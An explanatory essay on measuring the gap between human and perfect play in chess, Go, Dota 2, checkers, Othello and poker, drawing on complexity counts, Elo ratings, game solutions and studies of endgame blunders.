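# How far human play is from perfect play in simple, complex and changing games

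## The question and the background it needs

Perfect play means never making a move that worsens the result a player can guarantee against the best possible opponent. This definition needs some adjusting for games with luck or hidden information. The best humans fall short of perfect play in chess, Go and most other games that people play seriously. The gap between their play and perfect play is harder to measure than it looks, even in games where machines passed the human champions years ago.

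IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024) records that AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a top Go professional 4–1 in March 2016 and the leading human player 3–0 in May 2017. In April 2019 OpenAI Five won 2–0 against OG, the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, but under restricted rules. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that the system could handle only 17 of the game's 117 playable characters.

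Each match showed which side was stronger, but not how far either side was from perfect play. A champion who loses to a program might be playing almost perfectly, with the program slightly closer to perfect, or both might be making serious mistakes that no human can see. The scoresheet would look the same in either case. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019), a blog essay, notes that a best possible chess player exists in theory, but that nobody knows how strong that player would be or how near the best programs have come. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced the exact result of checkers under perfect play and pointed out that programs for chess, Othello and Scrabble were already superhuman without being perfect.

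There are two competing expectations about how far human play falls short of perfect play. One is that the gap is larger in games that are complex, new and often changed, because players have more to learn and less time to learn it before it goes out of date. The other is that complexity alone is a poor predictor of the gap, because much of a very large game may never matter when choosing a good move. Which is right matters for forecasting when AI will overtake humans in a given field.

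### Chess, Go and Dota 2

Chess is played by two people on a board of 64 squares, and each side starts with 16 pieces. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Chess descends from an Indian game of about the sixth century, and its rules have been nearly the same since the late fifteenth century, when the queen and bishop gained their long-range moves. On a typical turn, a player has about 35 legal moves to choose from.

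Go originated in China over 3,000 years ago, according to *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016), and the earliest written record of it dates from 548 BCE. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. The stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The game ends after two passes in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives points to compensate for moving second. A player typically has about 250 moves to choose from each turn.

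Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, grew out of a fan-made modification of an earlier game. The Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022) repeats a description of it as a "mixture of chess and basketball". Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold during the match to buy items that make the hero stronger. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and everyone plays at once instead of taking turns. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, whereas in chess and Go both players see the whole board.

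The number of choices is very large and a little arbitrary. Berner and colleagues divided continuous play into about 20,000 decision points per match and counted 8,000 to 80,000 available actions at each, depending on the hero.

Dota 2 also keeps changing. OpenAI (2018) counted an update about every two weeks. Many are small, but some change large parts of the game. *Dota 2 Patch 7.42* (Adam, 2026) reports that the update of 18 November 2026 raised every hero's base health from 120 to 200, changed the economy and the shape of the map, and adjusted nearly every hero.

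### Two ways to count a game

The usual measures of a game's complexity come from Allis's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994). One of them, state-space complexity, is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. For tic-tac-toe, this can be counted by hand. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. The crosses must equal the noughts or outnumber them by one, which cuts the total to 6,046. Excluding boards where play continued after someone had completed a line of three reduces it to 5,478.

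Game-tree complexity is the number of lines of play a brute-force search would have to examine to settle a game's result from the start. In Allis's version, this is the number of endpoints in a search that tries every legal move for both sides, just deep enough to make the result certain. Suppose White has 30 legal moves and Black can answer each in 20 ways, at least one of which is checkmate. The result is certain after two steps, so the tree has 30 × 20 = 600 endpoints.

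Nobody can carry out that count for chess, so Allis approximated it as b^d, where b is the average number of legal moves and d is the length of an average game in plies (a ply is one move by one player). For chess, 35 moves over 80 plies gives roughly 10^123. The exponents are uncertain because they depend heavily on the assumed game length. Allis assumed 150 plies for Go, which gives 10^360, but another published average of 211 plies gives about 10^506. Hsu's survey still uses Allis's tree estimates for checkers, chess and Go.

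Counts of positions have improved a good deal since 1994. For chess, Tromp (2025) estimates the number by sampling in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Tromp built a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that is certain to contain every legal position, drew two million of them at random, and, with other programmers' help, determined whether each could arise in a real game. About one in eighteen could, which gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10^44, with a margin of error under one per cent. For Go, Tromp and Farnebäck computed the exact number.

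| Game | Positions | Moves per turn | Plies per game | Game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 2.8 | 70 | 10^31 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
| Go (19×19) | 2.08 × 10^170 | 250 | 150 | 10^360 |

The checkers figure comes from Schaeffer and colleagues and includes some positions that no game can reach. Allis's older estimate was 10^18.

The position counts in the table are only a loose guide to how hard each game is to solve. Go-moku, or five-in-a-row on a 15×15 board, has up to about 10^105 positions, vastly more than chess, yet Allis solved two versions of it in 1992, because a run of threats leaves the opponent hardly any sensible replies. Othello has far fewer positions, about 10^28, but was not solved until 2023. The proof for checkers required searching only about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. Whether the counts are a better guide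 to human error is a separate question.

Nobody has a comparable figure for Dota 2, and it isn't clear that one would mean much. Heroes move through continuous space, so the number of actions depends on how finely one divides space and time. OpenAI's 2018 post gave about 1,000 valid actions at a time, leaving out the continuous part of each action, while the later paper gave 8,000 to 80,000. With 20,000 steps, b^d for a single hero is therefore anywhere from 10^60,000 to about 10^98,000, and most of the lines counted differ only in small changes to the hero's position. OpenAI also noted that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, while almost every move in chess or Go matters strategically. Hidden information complicates the count further, because two identical maps are different problems for players who have seen different parts of them. Any count would also apply to only one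 version of the rules.

### Elo ratings

Playing strength needs a scale as well, and the commonest is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo. Each player has one number. If player A's number is D points above player B's, then A's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players get 0.5. For D = 200, the power of ten is 10^(-0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, about 0.76. For D = 400 it is 1/1.1, about 0.91. An average of 0.76 over a hundred games might come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula treats the two alike. After a game both ratings shift according to how far the result departed from the expected score, so a win over a stronger opponent earns more than a win over a weaker one.

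The formula uses only the difference D, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to other players in the same pool, and ratings from different games cannot be compared. In chess, 2500 is the threshold for the grandmaster title. In Dota 2, which has its own matchmaking rating, OpenAI's 2018 post placed a team rated 2500 in the 46th percentile, slightly below the median.

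Rating differences can't be compared between games either. If A is rated 200 points above B in a game without draws, A wins about 76% of single games. If a best-of-three match counted as one game, A would win about 85% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 308 points, even though neither player's skill has changed. A rating difference measures how reliably the better player wins, which depends on skill, the length of the contest and the part luck plays in it.

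Even within chess, humans and programs form separate rating pools, since humans mostly play rated games against humans and programs against programs. The 2019 blog essay warned that the two sets of ratings might be drifting apart because there are too few games between the pools. Lopsided matches do little to connect them, because a side that wins twenty games out of twenty might be 800 points stronger or far more. The Elo scale also has no built-in maximum. A perfect player would have some rating in the pool, but finding it takes more than the ratings alone.

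### Engines and self-play

An engine is a program that plays a game or evaluates its positions. Most chess engines look ahead to some depth, trying their own moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. They score the position at the end of each line of play, then work backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search lets them skip lines that cannot affect the result. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in the best case this reduces the number of positions searched from about b^d to b^(d/2), where b is the typical number of moves available in a position and d is the search depth in plies (single moves by one side). For ten plies of chess, that means some 50 million positions instead of nearly 3 × 10^15.

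The score an engine gives the position at the end of a line is nearly always an estimate, unless the search reaches the end of the game or a database of positions with known results. In older engines, programmers wrote the rules for this estimate by hand. The leading engines now use neural networks, and those that rely on them most examine fewer positions but evaluate each one more thoroughly. Anyone who uses an engine to mark human moves is therefore usually relying on strong estimates rather than proven results.

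Self-play is training in which a program learns by playing against versions of itself. OpenAI Five began with random settings and no human games to copy. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions, which kept it from settling into a narrow style that beat only its latest opponent. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the network to make actions that had led to good results more likely. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly, but within days they were using basic human strategies. By OpenAI's count, the program played about 45,000 years of games in ten months. No human can practice that much, but even this much practice doesn't guarantee perfect play, because the program learns only from the opponents and situations it meets in training.

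### Complexity, study and stability

The expectation about complex, young, often-patched games combines three factors that can vary separately: the game's complexity, how much serious study people have put into it, and its stability. Stability means how long the rules have gone unchanged, so that what players learned last year still helps this year.

A game's age is a poor measure of how much people have studied it. Awari, a traditional African board game with about 10^12 positions, is old, small and stable, yet in 1994 Allis could find no official human champions to measure programs against. Dota 2 is young, but Berner and colleagues report that between 500,000 and a million people were playing it at any one time from 2013 to 2019. By 2022, people had played more than five billion matches. Its professionals train year-round for large prizes.

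A game's stability can change while its complexity stays nearly the same. Rambler's *Valve выпустила патч 7.41e для Dota 2 перед The International 2026* (2026) reports that Valve altered more than 50 Dota 2 heroes two weeks before the 2026 world championship and chose that version for the tournament. The game had about as many possible positions as before, by any count, but some of what the teams had learned about those heroes was out of date. If the rules were instead frozen for ten years, the game would stay just as complex while players kept adding to what they knew about it.

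Chess and Dota 2 differ in size, in the stability of their rules and in how long professionals have played them, so comparing them couldn't show which of these factors caused any difference in the gap between human and perfect play. Chess and Go make a better comparison because they differ enormously in size, but both have had stable rules and professional players for generations.

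## What perfect play means in different kinds of game

### Working backward from the end

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches can win at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player facing four or five can win by leaving three, so a player facing six loses with perfect play by the opponent. The pattern continues for larger piles. With perfect play, the player to move loses if the number of matches is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. With ten matches, the perfect move is to take one, leaving nine.

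The same reasoning works for chess and Go in principle. The rules determine the result of every finished game. A position one move before the end is worth the best result the player to move can reach, a position two moves before the end depends on those values, and so on back to the start. If a White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, White always chooses the move with the highest value and Black the move with the lowest, which is why the method is called minimax.

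The argument needs a game with no chance, no hidden information and a guaranteed end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that chess qualifies. Both players see the whole board, nobody rolls dice, and a rule allows a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. So every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, whether or not anyone knows which. Go needs a rule against endless repetition to guarantee that play ends. Dice alone don't rule out the method. In backgammon, the value before a roll is the average over the possible rolls, so the game's value is an average result instead of a certain one.

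MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* attributes this backward reasoning to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Textbooks often credit it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, written decades earlier, but according to MacTutor, Zermelo did not use it.

Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect playing chess. They look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Nobody has proved which it would be, though a draw seems very likely. The chess-engine developer cosmobobak (a pseudonym) estimates that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, has under a 1% chance of beating itself from the normal starting position.

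Shannon proved that White can at least draw in a variant of chess where players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, with no winning move either. The proof doesn't identify any good moves. For real chess, exact results exist only near the end of the game. Tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and the release described in Lichess' *Op1* added a large share of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice.

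In Go, the value can also be a margin in points. Analysis with KataGo, an open-source Go engine, suggests that the first player wins by 8 points under perfect play on a 7×7 board with Japanese rules. Counting points creates a second standard of perfection. A safe move that gives up 5 points of a 20-point lead is perfect if only winning counts, but it is a 5-point mistake if the margin counts. Strong players make such moves on purpose to avoid an upset.

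### Many different players are perfect

Minimax gives each position a value but often leaves the choice of move open. Suppose White has two moves in a drawn position, one quiet and one sharp. All 20 of Black's replies to the quiet move hold the draw, while 19 of the 20 replies to the sharp move lose. Both moves are worth 0 because Black can draw against either. A perfect player may therefore choose either, although the sharp move is much better against an opponent who makes mistakes.

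Perfect players can still play very differently. One might choose at random among the moves that keep the draw. It would never lose, but it would rarely make the game difficult for its opponent, and it would be as likely to open by pushing an edge pawn as by taking the center. Another might choose the drawing move that its opponent is most likely to answer wrongly.

In an online discussion of how highly a perfect chess player would rate, a commenter called polytope considered a player that chooses at random among the moves that preserve the result. Polytope predicted that it would throw away small advantages in the opening for no reason and drift into a worse position, until so few drawing moves remained that it had to play well. Polytope also described a player that uses Stockfish to choose among the same moves. This player is equally faultless but would probably keep up more pressure and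 win more often against imperfect opponents.

In the same discussion, cosmobobak considered a player that maximizes its expected score against one particular opponent. Against Stockfish, it would even make a losing move if it knew that Stockfish wouldn't punish the move. This player isn't perfect in the sense used here, because it sometimes gives up a guaranteed draw. Yet cosmobobak expected it to beat Stockfish from the starting position, and guessed that it would be rated thousands of points higher than a player that chooses arbitrarily among sound moves.

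The Elo formula shows how little faultless play might earn. Suppose the random player draws 98% of its games against a 3600-rated engine and wins the other 2%. Its score is

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

and turning the formula around gives a rating difference of

D = 400 × log10(0.51/0.49) ≈ 7

So a player that never makes a mistake would rate about 3607. If a trap-setting player won 30% of its games against the same engine and drew the rest, it would score 0.65 and rate about 3708. A 1,000-point lead requires a score of 0.997, so cosmobobak's guess of a lead of thousands of points holds only if the opponent-specific player wins nearly every game. This could happen against a program that always answers the same way, because the player could keep repeating one winning game.

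The rating also depends on the opponents. If the random player met only 2000-rated amateurs, and won 10% of those games and drew the rest, it would rate about 2035. Uri Blass raised this objection to any single figure for a perfect player in the forum thread *Perfect play*. Kai Laskos replied that one could settle the matter by fixing the perfect player's method and testing it against a series of increasingly strong engines. Laskos suggested using a complete tablebase that ranks moves by the distance to the next capture or pawn move. That would determine how to play won and lost positions, but drawn positions have no such distance, so the player would still need a way to choose among drawing moves. Against strong engines, most of its rating would depend on that choice.

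Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, uses a different standard in the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He defines a "top-class" player as one that scores at least 0.25 points a game against every possible opponent, including one designed to exploit its weaknesses. By the Elo formula, no opponent could be more than about 190 points stronger than such a player. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines are already top-class at slow time controls, provided they vary their play a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew the program could steer it toward positions where it errs. Nobody can check directly whether an engine is top-class, because the definition covers every possible opponent.

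### Games with hidden information

When players can't see everything, the usual approach is to judge a player by how it does against its worst possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at once, and any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it. A player can avoid this by choosing at random, with each option equally likely. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, every opponent then averages exactly 0 against that player.

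When both players mix this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the game's value on average against any opponent, so it serves as perfect play. A player using it can still lose a particular round or hand of poker.

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses per game, compared with the game's value, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Take someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. They break even against an equilibrium player, as everyone does. Against constant paper, rock loses, scissors wins and paper ties, so their average is

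0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. The best reply is always to play paper, which wins an average of 0.25 a game, while always playing rock breaks even and always playing scissors loses. The player's exploitability, or worst-case loss, is therefore 0.25 a game. Measured by results against a perfect opponent, however, the player's gap from perfect play is zero, because the equilibrium player does not try to punish a predictable opponent. In a rock-paper-scissors league, the equilibrium player would finish near the middle, behind anyone who had learned to exploit the weaker players.

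Poker is less extreme, because an equilibrium player profits from some mistakes, such as an opponent folding a hand that was certain to win. But against an equilibrium player, some hands are worth the same whether they are bluffed or given up, so an opponent who bluffs too often with them loses nothing. Only a player who adjusts to the excess bluffing can profit from it.

Calculating exploitability requires a player's whole strategy, including what they would do in situations that never came up. Researchers can inspect a program's strategy, but they have to infer a human's from a sample of games. This is feasible in rock-paper-scissors. Over 100 rounds, the player above would choose rock about 50 times instead of the 33 expected from random play, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. Poker has far too many situations for this, and people change their habits when they start losing. Exploiting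 someone is also risky, because a player who switches to constant paper to beat the rock habit will lose a full point per round to anyone who notices and plays scissors.

### Teams, several sides and physical limits

In Dota 2, one team's win is the other's loss, so the same definition would work if each team were a single player. But each team has five players, who notice different things and don't have time to tell each other all of it.

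In a made-up game, two attackers each choose the top or bottom lane, while a defender guards one of the two lanes. The attackers win if they both choose the unguarded lane. If they can toss a coin together in secret, they always choose the same lane and win half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they choose the same lane only half the time and win 25% of games, and no other way of choosing separately guarantees more. So perfect play for this team is worth 50% or 25%, depending on whether its members can coordinate. Without the shared coin, the game has no single value, because the attackers can guarantee themselves only 25%, while the defender can guarantee only that they win no more than 50%.

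Team games can also have several equilibria with different values. Suppose the defender is removed, and the team scores two points if both players go top, one if both go bottom and none if they split up. Both going top is an equilibrium. Both going bottom is too, because a player who switches alone lowers the team's score from one to zero. In a two-player game with opposed interests, every equilibrium is worth the same, and a player can safely follow any of them. In this team game, the bottom equilibrium is worth half as much as the top one, and teammates who follow different equilibria score nothing. It is therefore hard to measure one player's mistake without specifying what the others were going to do.

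In Dota 2, perfect play could mean the best possible play by a single mind controlling all five heroes, or the best that five people with separate views and limited time to talk could manage. Human teams are at least as far from the first standard as from the second, and possibly much further.

In games with three or more players, the result a player can guarantee may be worth very little. Suppose three players divide a prize by majority vote. Any two can share it and leave the third with nothing, so no player can guarantee getting anything, even though the whole prize always goes to someone. Many board games have a milder form of this problem, in which a player with no chance of winning decides which of the others wins. An equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player here, because it only ensures that no one gains by changing strategy alone. Two opponents who both change can still leave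 the third worse off.

Video games raise a further problem because their players also need to act quickly. Suppose an attack lands 150 milliseconds after its first visible sign, and a person needs about 250 milliseconds to see something and press a key. No human can dodge the attack by reacting to it, but a program with a 50-millisecond delay could dodge it every time. Each hit the human takes is an error when measured against that program, but may not be one when measured against perfect play under a 250-millisecond delay.

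The same choice arises over how many commands a player can give per minute, how accurately they can aim and how much of the map they can take in at once. These limits also affect strategy, since a unit that is useful only with ten commands a second might be worth buying for a machine but not for a human. "Perfect" has no definite meaning until someone sets these limits, and a worst-case measure needs limits for the opponent too.

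Time limits create a milder version of this problem in chess. Regan estimates in the University at Buffalo notes that titled players play worse in fast online games against each other, by the equivalent of more than 600 rating points. The same players' distance from perfect play therefore depends heavily on how long they have to think.

### Units for the gap

Rating points are the natural unit for predicting a match, but any rating difference partly reflects how well the stronger player sets problems for the opponent, as well as how many mistakes the weaker player makes.

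Average error measures the value lost per move. With exact values, most of a strong chess player's moves would lose nothing, and a few would lose half a point or a whole one. Engines instead score positions on a sliding scale, usually in pawns. Shannon explained that an extra queen may win easily and an extra pawn only with great difficulty, although a player of unlimited intellect would treat any winning advantage alike. An engine's score therefore reflects how hard a position is to play as well as its likely result. The player that picks at random among drawing moves would show a large average error without making a real mistake. Zero error would show only that the player's moves agreed with the engine's, not that they were perfect. In the University at Buffalo notes, Regan reports that leading engines pick the same move in only about three positions out of four.

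Handicap stones measure the head start a human would need for an even match against a perfect Go player. This unit is concrete and doesn't depend on a pool of rated players. But a perfect player who gives a large handicap starts in a lost position. If only winning counts, every move in that position is perfect, because none can make the result worse. To win anyway, the player needs to know where humans are likely to go wrong, which perfect play doesn't require. Counting points helps somewhat in Go, because the player can still try to lose by as few points as possible. Chess has no margin of defeat, so this doesn't help a player who starts without a knight.

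Measuring worst-case loss, or exploitability, doesn't require a rating pool or a choice among perfect players, but the measure can be so strict that it gives strong and weak players the same result. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, and a grandmaster always answers the same position with the same move. If an opponent who knows this can steer every game toward one losing mistake, the grandmaster scores zero instead of half a point, which is the same worst-case loss as a beginner's.

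## Human errors in games and endgames that have been solved

Once someone has computed the true value of every position in a game, anyone can check a human move by comparing the values of the positions before and after it. A move that makes the value worse is an error, and any other move is perfect, even if it looks clumsy. Every other way of estimating the gap between human and perfect play uses an engine's evaluation or a match result instead of the true value.

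### How a solution marks a move

Researchers usually solve a large game by working from both its start and its end. They work backward from the end, as in the game with the pile of matches. In checkers, this means finding the value of every position with one piece, then two, then three, and so on. According to *Checkers Is Solved*, the team had found the value of every position with up to ten pieces by 2005, about 39 trillion positions. One of these positions is a win that takes 279 plies.

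From the starting position, the search runs forward until its lines reach the database. To prove that Black can at least draw, it needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, but it must cover every White reply. For example, when Black opens by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13, White has seven replies. The team proved that one of them leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. White can't do better than the drawing reply, so Black's opening move is worth a draw. The proof didn't require checking whether any of the other six replies loses for White.

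This shortcut made the proof possible, but it makes human error harder to study. The proof doesn't show whether a person who chose one of those six replies lost the game by doing so or did no harm. Checkers is therefore only weakly solved, meaning that researchers know the result of perfect play and a way to secure it from the start. Judging any move in any game requires a strong solution, which gives the value of every position that can arise. For checkers, a strong solution exists only for positions with ten pieces or fewer.

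The proof still allows a rough check on what human experts believed. Grandmasters had correctly thought for decades that checkers was a draw. When the team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, it found only unimportant human mistakes. Experts did worse away from the main lines. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes one position that masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until the checkers program Chinook showed in less than a second that it wasn't.

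### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, probably came closer to perfect play than anyone else in a serious board game. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. The University of Alberta's Chinook project, on a web page also titled *Marion Tinsley*, counts nine since 1954, while *Checkers Is Solved* counts three from 1950 to 1991, before he lost two games to Chinook in 1992.

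Counting a player's losses understates their errors, because a mistake leads to a loss only when the opponent notices it and knows how to punish it. Most of Tinsley's opponents played for a draw rather than a win. Draws were also easy to get in checkers. The Independent reported that top players had largely abandoned games with a free choice of opening, because anyone with a good enough memory could follow known lines to a draw. Championship games instead began from one of 142 openings drawn by lot, some of them very difficult for one side.

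Chinook tested Tinsley harder. Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta had started the project in 1989, and the program took risks that human opponents avoided. Tinsley won their 1992 match in London by four wins to two, with 33 draws, and one of his wins came by forfeit when Chinook stopped working in a drawn position. Schaeffer, in *Man Versus Machine*, goes through the match game by game and identifies three occasions when Tinsley seems to have thrown away half a point or more:

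- In game 7 he had a winning move and missed it. After the game he maintained that the move only drew, but he conceded the next morning that it won.
- In game 8 he chose a move that seemed to simplify a complicated position, and lost. He showed afterwards that another move was much better.
- In game 14 he made a losing mistake in a position that Chinook's search rated as even. The program had found at least one move that would have drawn.

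If Tinsley made about 20 moves in a typical game, three errors in 38 games is roughly one in 250 moves. The true rate could be higher, because mistakes that neither side noticed would not be counted. The moves were also judged in 1992, long before checkers was solved, using Chinook's searches and the players' own analysis.

Later analysis can change which move is considered the losing mistake. The Checker Maven, a checkers publication, analyzed a game between Tinsley and a player named Hellman with an ordinary engine. Ed Gilbert then checked the game with a ten-piece database and found that the position at the start of the analysis was a draw. Hellman made the losing mistake later, on move 18, when another move would still have drawn.

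Tinsley's judgment could be better than a deep search. In a 1990 game, Chinook searched 20 moves ahead and judged that its tenth move gave it an advantage. Tinsley immediately said that Schaeffer, who was moving the pieces, would regret it. Chinook lost, and Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen the win through to the end by move 11. Schaeffer calculates that the program would have needed to look 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost. He attributes Tinsley's skill to an extraordinary memory and intense study. One acquaintance recalled that Tinsley studied eight hours a day, five days a week, when he was young.

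A rematch in 1994 might have narrowed the estimate, but Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws and died the next year. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. Even so, the best human record in checkers suggests about one result-changing error every dozen or so games, against an opponent that was itself far from perfect. A perfect player that was also good at setting traps might have provoked more errors.

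### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any lines of enemy discs they trap between their own. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that the game is a draw with perfect play, as human experts had predicted.

Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, treating mirror images as the same and leaving out positions where the player to move has no legal move. The Othello engine Edax estimated the value of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw with perfect play. A modified version of Edax confirmed all 2,587 estimates by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions.

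This too is a weak solution. The resulting program never loses, but Takizawa doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder. It therefore can't judge every move in an expert's game, although checking the second half of a game is feasible. At the speeds Takizawa reports, solving a position with 36 empty squares took about half a minute on average on one 3 GHz processor core, and some positions took far longer. A study of expert errors could start with the French Othello Federation's collection of games. Takizawa used 61,549 of them, played from 2001 to 2020, but only to choose between positions with equal estimates, and didn't measure the experts' error rate.

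### Poker

A good poker player sometimes bluffs and sometimes folds with the same cards, so researchers measure a strategy's exploitability, its average loss to the best possible opponent, rather than grading single moves. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, computed a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself and, at each decision, tracked how much better each alternative would have done. It then shifted toward the alternatives that would have gained the most. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this process approaches an equilibrium.

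The final strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Even after a lifetime of play, a perfect opponent who was ahead could hardly be confident that the lead wasn't luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Results vary by about five big blinds from hand to hand, so the average over that lifetime would still be uncertain by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. For this reason, "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game essentially solved.

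The best evidence on human play comes from a larger version of poker in which players can bet any amount. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018) describes how Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading specialists over 120,000 hands in 2017. The professionals lost an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, about a fifth of the 0.75 they would have lost by folding every hand.

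The professionals' exploitability could be much larger than Libratus's win rate against them, because Libratus mostly followed an approximate equilibrium and didn't try to exploit the habits of particular opponents. Its strategy also changed between sessions, as the program repaired weaknesses.

### Blunders in chess endgames

Tablebases provide a strong solution for the final stage of chess. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used them to check human moves. They extracted every position with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an online server and a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. After removing positions where the player to move was already lost and so couldn't make an error, they had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as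 a blunder if it made the game's value worse for the player who made it.

They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 20 moves are legal and 18 of them throw away the win or the draw, the blunder potential is 0.9. A player who chose moves at random would blunder 90% of the time there. Real players do much better, and a simple model roughly matches how much better. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the chance of a blunder is then

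β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these blunder rates:

| Blunder potential | Online amateurs | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The last row shows that the world's strongest players fall somewhat short of perfect play even with six pieces left, in positions where most of the available moves are wrong. The difference between the two columns doesn't reflect skill alone, because many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game, while the top players were playing in international tournaments.

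The difficulty of the position mattered more than Anderson and colleagues expected. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased errors more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. The researchers also trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered, on a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was 75% accurate using only measures of difficulty, 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time left on the clock.

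Skill still matters because small differences per move add up over a game. A player who blunders on 2% of moves has about a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, while one who blunders on 4% has only about a 20% chance. Differences in skill were also clearer among players facing exactly the same position. Across 25 common positions, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

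In a few positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so these blunders weren't calculated gambles. The researchers didn't explain the pattern.

Amateurs blundered much more often in the last few seconds on their clock, but their blunder rate was nearly flat once they had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because they thought longest when they didn't know what to do.

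Blunder potential describes one position, whereas state-space complexity describes a whole game. A huge game might have many good moves on most turns, while a small one might regularly have only one. Blunder potential also doesn't account for how easy the right move is to see. If the only sound move is to recapture a queen, the blunder potential may be 0.95, but nearly everyone will find the move.

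### Eight pieces and the limits of tablebases

Tablebases are still growing, but slowly. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that each extra piece has multiplied the storage needed by more than 100. The partial eight-piece release of February 2026 limited the storage needed by covering only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but, according to Lichess, about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, because all eight pairs of opposing pawns are on the board at the start and one often survives.

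The release includes several famous endings that top players got wrong. Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, drew an ending against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 that was a win for White. Peter Leko could have won a position against Alexander Beliavsky in 2000 that players would normally expect to be a draw. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, a bishop move was the only way to draw, which analysts took about thirty years to establish. Lichess picked these games because they are interesting, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

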